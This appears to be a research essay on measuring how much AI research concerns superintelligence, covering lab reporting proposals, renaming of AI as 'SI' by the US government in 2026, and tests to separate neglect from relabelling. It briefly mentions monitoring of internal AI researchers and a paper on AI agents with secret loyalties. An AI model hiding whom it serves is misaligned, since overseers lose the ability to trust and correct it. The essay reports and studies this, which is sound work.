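Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report standard figures to the government and to independent auditors. They argue that current rules either cover companies' internal use of AI poorly or don't specify what companies must report. Anthropic and OpenAI have already published some of these figures voluntarily.

| What companies would report | Why it matters | What is public |
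| --- | --- | --- |
| How research spending divides among people, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI researchers | Needed to estimate r and to see whether experiments are the bottleneck | Anthropic's total research spending and a rough split of its computing power |
| The share of research contributions that AI systems make | An early sign that an intelligence explosion has begun | Anthropic's automation index and OpenAI's count of agent-workdays |
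| The pace of progress, such as gains in the efficiency of algorithms | Another early sign | METR's estimate for Anthropic |
| How a company decides to widen internal use of AI researchers, how it oversees them, and what incidents occur | Shows how far people remain in control | Anthropic's monitoring figures and some incident reports |

The paper also suggests that governments could place independent auditors inside companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places inspectors at power stations. The division of spending would be the most useful figure for measuring research on superintelligence, because it would show changes that paper counts and surveys would miss. For example, a lab that moved computing power from customers to AI systems that were developing their own successors would be doing large-scale work on building superintelligence, whatever it called the project.

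METR's assessment tested this kind of access and showed its difficulties. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, its own estimates of how models were progressing and interviews with researchers. Anthropic had the right to remove anything confidential before publication, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and say where they depended on redacted material. It added that much of this material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it.

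McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason has some force, because a public list of what speeds up AI research would help anyone who wants to build superintelligence quickly. It also applies to much of what Chan and colleagues want reported. Labs could avoid most of the problem by giving the data to auditors and governments in confidence, though the public would then have to trust what those bodies said about it.

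## Whether the field pursues superintelligence under other names

A low count of research on superintelligence could mean that researchers do little of this work, or that they do a good deal of it under other names. Both could be true. Safety work on superintelligence could be scarce while labs do plenty of work on building it under headings such as "reasoning" and "agents".

The wording explanation is at least plausible, because AI researchers have changed the name of their most ambitious goal several times.

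### From human-level AI to AGI

The computer scientist John McCarthy introduced the phrase "artificial intelligence" in 1955, when he and three colleagues proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College based on the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. Such ambitions later became an embarrassment. The British government cut its support for AI after a critical report in 1973, and the market for expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's knowledge as rules, collapsed in the late 1980s. Many researchers stopped talking about human-level machines, and some replaced "AI" with terms such as "machine learning" or "knowledge-based systems" when describing their work. In 2015, LeCun was still worried about the damage that hype had done.

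McCarthy thought this retreat had gone too far. In a 1996 paper, *From Here to Human-Level AI*, he complained that slow progress and pressure to exploit existing results had led many people to redefine AI, sometimes in ways that ruled out human-level AI. Under these definitions, people still did parts of the task that a human-level program would have to do itself. For example, a program that diagnoses infections from a form leaves a doctor to decide what belongs on the form.

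Nils Nilsson of Stanford University made a similar complaint in 1995, when he wrote that the field had moved from general problem-solving toward programs with one narrow skill. In his 2005 article *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, he argued that human-level AI would be able to automate most paid work, and that researchers should build general systems that can learn a job instead of a separate program for each job. Goldfeder and colleagues quote his standard, that such a system could do "the tasks for which humans get paid", and note that OpenAI's charter echoes it. OpenAI, founded ten years after Nilsson's article, uses the name AGI for a similar goal.

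These complaints count against the view that the field has always pursued the same goal under changing names, because McCarthy and Nilsson believed that most of their colleagues had stopped pursuing that goal. A change of vocabulary can also change the work, since students who learn that serious people don't discuss human-level AI will choose other thesis topics.

People who still wanted to pursue the original goal adopted the term "AGI". The physicist Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper on military technology, and Shane Legg and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel popularised it in the 2000s. Goertzel co-edited a book with that title in 2007, and an annual conference began in 2008. The obvious alternative, "strong AI", was confusing because the philosopher John Searle had used it since 1980 for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind.

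The new label also made these researchers easier to count. In 2017 Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, searched for active projects to build AGI and found 45, mostly in universities and companies. DeepMind and OpenAI were among the largest, along with the Human Brain Project, a European effort to simulate the brain. Baum repeated the search in 2020 with McKenna Fitzgerald and Aaron Boddy and found 72 projects in 37 countries.

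By 2017, two years after Sofge doubted that superintelligence was a serious research priority, Baum could list dozens of attempts to build general AI. But general AI need not be superintelligent, and a list of projects counts DeepMind the same as a couple of people sharing code. It is also unclear which projects belong on the list, since many neuroscientists in the Human Brain Project presumably wanted to understand the brain, not to build a mind. Baum's counts still give limited support to the wording explanation for work on building AI, because a search for "superintelligence" would have missed most of the people closest to the subject.

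### Is AGI already the field's goal?

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, writes in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that narrow AI "has never been the true goal of the field" and that researchers have always wanted general systems. His best evidence is that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all began with the specific aim of developing AGI. This is good evidence about those four companies, but his claim is too strong for the whole field, since McCarthy and Nilsson complained in the 1990s that the field had lost sight of that goal.

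Some opponents of the goal agree with Aguirre that it now has great influence. In *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that researchers have come to steer by AGI and should stop. They list six ways in which talk of AGI makes it harder to choose good goals:

- People use the same word and assume they agree, though they mean different things.
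- Vague goals produce claims that no experiment could refute.
- Researchers treat political and ethical choices, such as which abilities matter, as purely technical ones.
- Incentives or luck decide which goals the field adopts, as when researchers chase top benchmark scores because these bring money and reputation.
- Researchers put off deciding what a tool is for by calling it general.
- Those without huge amounts of computing power, and experts from other disciplines, have little say.

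They propose that the field pursue many specific goals and let more people help choose them. They admit they can't rule out the objection that a better definition of AGI would solve these problems, but they argue that a single unifying goal conflicts with having many goals, and that the word is now so hyped that careful definitions won't fix it.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a good case against the term "AGI". Dropping it might not change the research much, because a lab could remove "AGI" from every paper and go on training the same models. They argue from examples and don't measure how many researchers have AGI in mind when they choose a project. If the field took their advice, keyword counts of "AGI" would fall whether or not the work changed. Papers would be easier to classify, though, because researchers would have to say exactly what they were trying to do.

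Goldfeder and colleagues also want to replace AGI as the goal, but their replacement is more ambitious in some respects. They argue that human intelligence isn't general, and that people seem general to themselves because they can't see the tasks they are unable to learn. Even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, plays poorly compared with an ordinary chess program. They also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no single learning method is best for every problem, to argue that an AI system with limited energy and hardware should do better by specialising.

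Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected to the claim that human brains aren't general. They say a brain doesn't have to be good at every possible task to be general, as long as it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both sides could be right about brains, since they disagree about whether "general" should describe what a system could learn in principle or what it can learn in practice.

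Goldfeder and colleagues call their new goal "superhuman adaptable intelligence." It covers useful tasks that humans can't do as well as those they can. They would measure it by how fast a system learns something new. They leave "useful" undefined, which weakens the claim that the goal is measurable, because someone has to decide which new tasks count.

Whether this is superintelligence under another name depends on whether superintelligence has to be a single system. Bostrom meant one intellect that is better than people at almost everything. Goldfeder and colleagues expect many specialists, with one system for folding proteins and another for folding laundry. A large enough collection of them could do everything Bostrom had in mind, though perhaps without the ability to plan across all those fields. Yet LeCun, one of the sceptics of 2015, co-wrote the paper. Most counts would misclassify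 the proposal, because a search for "superintelligence" could easily miss it and a search for "AGI" would find a paper that rejects AGI.

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, a 2022 study by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, examined the stated purposes of influential papers. The team read 100 highly cited papers from ICML and NeurIPS, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019, and noted every quality that the authors presented as a merit of their work. They found 59 such values, and the most common included performance, generalisation, efficiency and novelty. Only 15 percent of the papers connected the project to a societal need, and 1 percent discussed possible harms.

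"Generalisation" is a misleading entry in this list, because in machine learning it usually means doing well on data the system did not see in training. A speech recogniser can do that without being generally intelligent.

Taken at face value, the study suggests that researchers aim for the next benchmark result rather than AGI, but abstracts are written for reviewers, who want to know whether a method beats the previous one. A researcher who privately hopes to build a superintelligence and one who only wants a better image classifier would praise their papers in much the same terms. The study also predates ChatGPT, so it doesn't show what a similar sample would contain now. It gives good reason to distrust abstracts as evidence of researchers' aims, which weakens any argument based on what papers don't mention, including the argument that superintelligence is neglected.

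### New labels for old work

The opposite mistake is also possible, because organisations can adopt the word "superintelligence" without doing new research, as the US government did on a large scale in autumn 2026.

The executive order of 29 September gives the new term "Super Intelligence", or "SI", the same legal meaning as "artificial intelligence", according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The National Institutes of Health's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026) defines SI for grant applicants as a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" in pursuit of objectives that people have set. This definition is broad enough to include a spam filter.

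NASA drew up a four-phase schedule for replacing "AI" with "SI", according to the Space.com article *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*. "Generative AI" becomes "generative SI", but staff may still write "machine learning" and "large language model". The technologies aren't changing. In a recording of an internal meeting, one participant objected that the two terms already meant different things and that swapping them would confuse people.

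The change matters for measuring research because the same agencies fund much of that research. The National Science Foundation's *Super Intelligence* describes the agency as "a major federal funder of SI research". Someone who took this literally could conclude that the United States had suddenly begun to fund superintelligence research at universities across the country.

Old records can mislead too. The order doesn't require agencies to alter historical documents, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), but some agencies have revised older web pages anyway. NIST, the government's standards agency, first published its page on AI in June 2017 and edited it the day after the order. The page is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), so a search by publication date would date federal work on superintelligence nine years too early. Similarly, the White House's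 *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* lists a July 2025 trade order as "The American SI Stack", though its original title referred to the "American AI Technology Stack".

A researcher could partly filter out the relabelled material by spelling, since the technology industry usually writes "superintelligence" as one word and the federal government writes it as two, but not everyone follows the pattern. The relabelling is also incomplete. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that half of the 12 Energy Department science projects in an announcement about "Super Intelligence" still used "AI", and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep the old term. A word count from late 2026 would therefore partly reflect which government an author works for.

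The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank in Washington, adopted the two-word spelling for a more substantial reason. On 2 November 2026 it renamed its AI policy programme "Super Intelligence Policy". Hammond explains in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* that "artificial intelligence" covers everything from chess engines to spam filters. He wants a term for persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts in several ways and may soon surpass people in every cognitive domain. He advises the government against applying the new name to just any algorithm, as the executive order does.

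Hammond's distinction is sensible, but he sets a lower bar for superintelligence than Bostrom did, and considers today's best models already superintelligent by any commonsense definition. His examples of recent publications in the new field include one on regulating humanoid robots without accidentally regulating Roombas, one on manufacturing in space, and one on the possibility that AI agents on government systems have secret loyalties. The last is the closest to the study of superintelligence, because a more intelligent agent would be better at hiding whom it served. The other two would be worth writing even if AI progress stopped next year. The foundation also continues to work on the full range of AI policy, so the new name is little evidence that its staff's work has changed.

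It also released a browser extension that changes "AI" to "SI" on every web page. A word count made with the extension on would greatly overstate how often those pages mention superintelligence.

Sometimes the work changes with the name. In May 2026 the US standards agency dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Consortium, a group of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the agency also changed the group's scope, created six task groups and invited new members. Outsiders can't easily tell how much changed in practice, because the agency had never published records of the consortium's meetings or achievements.

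### Five projects under two definitions

A small example makes it easier to see how much depends on definitions. Suppose a lab has 60 researchers and five projects:

- One team scales up reinforcement learning to make a general language model better at long tasks.
- One team builds an agent that designs and runs machine-learning experiments.
- One team studies the internal activity of a model the lab already sells.
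- One team improves a speech recogniser.
- Two mathematicians prove a theorem about when a goal-directed agent, however capable, would let people switch it off.

Under a narrow definition, a project is about superintelligence only if it explicitly deals with systems that outperform the best humans. Under a broad definition, a project also counts if its results could help someone build or control such a system.

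| Project | Narrow | Broad | Researchers | Share of computing power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scaling reinforcement learning | No | Yes (building) | 30 | 80% |
| Agent that runs experiments | No | Yes (building) | 10 | 10% |
| Interpretability of a present model | No | Yes (safety) | 8 | 2% |
| Speech recogniser | No | No | 10 | 8% |
| Theorem about controllable agents | Yes (safety) | Yes (safety) | 2 | about 0% |
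| **Total that counts, narrow** | **1 of 5** | | **2 of 60 (3%)** | **about 0%** |
| **Total that counts, broad** | | **4 of 5** | **50 of 60 (83%)** | **92%** |

The same lab devotes either almost none or nearly all of its effort to superintelligence, depending on the definition. Under the narrow definition, none of its work counts as building superintelligence, even though 40 of its researchers are making general models more capable or automating AI research.

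Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, shows how far apart the definitions are. They agree on two projects of the five, the recogniser and the theorem, so the observed agreement is 0.4. The narrow definition accepts 20 percent of the projects and the broad one 80 percent, so chance alone would produce agreement on

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

of them. Kappa is then

κ = (0.4 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32) ≈ 0.12

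which is little better than sorting at random.

The broad definition could be stretched to include all five projects. A lab could use its speech recogniser to transcribe millions of hours of video into training text for its next model. The recogniser would then count because it helped to build a more capable system, and the definition would no longer exclude anything.

The two definitions disagree only about scaling, the experiment-running agent and interpretability. Disagreement over how much research concerns superintelligence is mostly about these three kinds of work, so collecting more papers on speech or more theorems will not settle it. Whether scaling and the agent count depends on what the teams expect their work to lead to.

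### Tests that could separate neglect from wording

Researchers could run several tests for which the two explanations predict different results, although some of the predictions are easy to confuse.

| Test | Expected if researchers do little of the work | Expected if they do it under other names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sort one set of papers under several definitions | The total stays low under every definition that looks at the content of the work and excludes ordinary machine learning | The total rises sharply once the sorter ignores vocabulary |
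| Compare a team before and after it adopts the name | New projects, staff and budgets arrive with the name | The team was already doing the same work |
| Ask staff how they spent their time | Few hours go to the subject | Many hours go to it, including among people who never use the word |
| Examine computing budgets | Most computing power serves customers or products close to release | A large share goes to experiments and AI researchers with no product in view |
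| Ask what would continue if superintelligence were impossible | Nearly every project continues | Many projects stop or shrink |

Loosening the definition of superintelligence research raises the number of papers that qualify, so a higher count proves nothing by itself. The people sorting the papers need to set their rules beforehand and base them on content. For safety papers, they could ask whether the method would still be useful if the system knew more than its overseer, and for papers on building systems, whether the system takes over part of AI research or improves its own training. They could also remove words such as "AGI" and "superintelligence" before sorting, so that papers are judged by their methods. To check the rules, they could apply them to papers from 2005. If nearly as large a share qualified then as now, the rules would probably be picking up ordinary machine learning.

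Silva and Oduro partly tested whether safety research on superintelligence goes by other names. Their model sorted papers by meaning rather than by keyword, and the subjects closest to superintelligence still made up well under 1 percent of them. Different wording therefore can't explain most of the shortage of published safety work, unless interpretability counts as safety work. Nobody seems to have run the same test on research into building superintelligence, where different wording is a much stronger explanation for the shortage.

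The comparison of teams before and after renaming is harder to interpret than the table suggests. If a team's work stays the same after it adopts the name, either it was already working on superintelligence or it still isn't. NASA's rover software didn't change when it became "SI", and that is no evidence that NASA had been building a superintelligence. So someone also has to judge the content of the work. Meta would be a good case to study because it formed its superintelligence division partly from existing teams. One could list those teams' papers, models and job advertisements for the year before and the year after.

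OpenAI moved the remaining members of its Superalignment team into other groups in 2024. If they kept publishing the same kind of research, a count of teams would overstate the drop in safety work on superintelligence, but if they switched to making current products behave better, OpenAI did cut that work. Anyone could check this by looking up the members' later papers, though that would miss work the company kept private.

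Asking staff is the most direct method, and existing surveys have hardly tried it. A good questionnaire would avoid the disputed words and ask people to divide their last working week among concrete activities, such as training general models, automating experiments, testing current models or improving products. People are more likely to remember last week accurately than to describe their job accurately in general. A separate question would ask whether they expect their work to contribute to AI that outperforms the best humans. Comparing the answers would show how much work on building superintelligence goes by another name.

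Rare activities are difficult to survey, however. Suppose 1 percent of researchers do safety work on superintelligence, and 2 percent of the others tick that box by mistake or because it sounds admirable. The survey would report

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02 ≈ 0.03

or three times the true share. Even without mistakes, a random sample of 1,000 people would find only about ten who do the work, and the estimate could easily be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.6 percent. The questionnaire would have to ask for details, such as the title of a current project, so that someone could check the unexpected answers. Frontier labs would also have to let their staff reply, which they may not.

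Computing budgets are harder to fake than survey answers, but they are weak evidence of motive unless the lab gives up money now, for example by turning away paying customers to free up chips for automated AI research. The two mathematicians in the example would not show up in any chip budget.

The remaining test is to consider which projects would continue if everyone became convinced that superintelligence was impossible. At least in principle, this test separates the two purposes most cleanly. The speech recogniser would continue, and so would most of the scaling, because companies would still pay for a better coding assistant. The interpretability team would keep working, since companies would still not want products that deceive their users. The experiment-running agent might survive on a smaller budget as a way to save staff time. The theorem could lose its purpose, though a mathematician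 might finish it out of curiosity. Four or five of the projects would therefore continue in some form, which would support something close to the neglect explanation.

Asking whether a project would continue without the hope of superintelligence tests its motives, not its effects. Engineers who scale reinforcement learning only to sell coding tools might still produce a superintelligence. It is also more informative to ask how much of the project's budget would disappear than whether the project would survive. If a company would cut its training budget by half, then half of that budget depends on the hope of something beyond present products. For neolabs, a useful opposite test is whether the company would continue if it could never sell anything before superintelligence arrived. Safe Superintelligence has organised itself on roughly that basis.

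People are bad at predicting what they would do in imaginary situations, and company executives have reasons not to answer candidly, but lawmakers could create something close to a real test. Giella reports that in early December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The September order required the president's science adviser to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" by late November, although, as Arnold & Porter note, the proposal need not be public and only Congress can change the law. If Congress restricted superintelligence under a narrow definition, companies would have to work out which of their projects the law covered, and their lawyers' objections to the wording would be some of the best evidence of what those projects are for.
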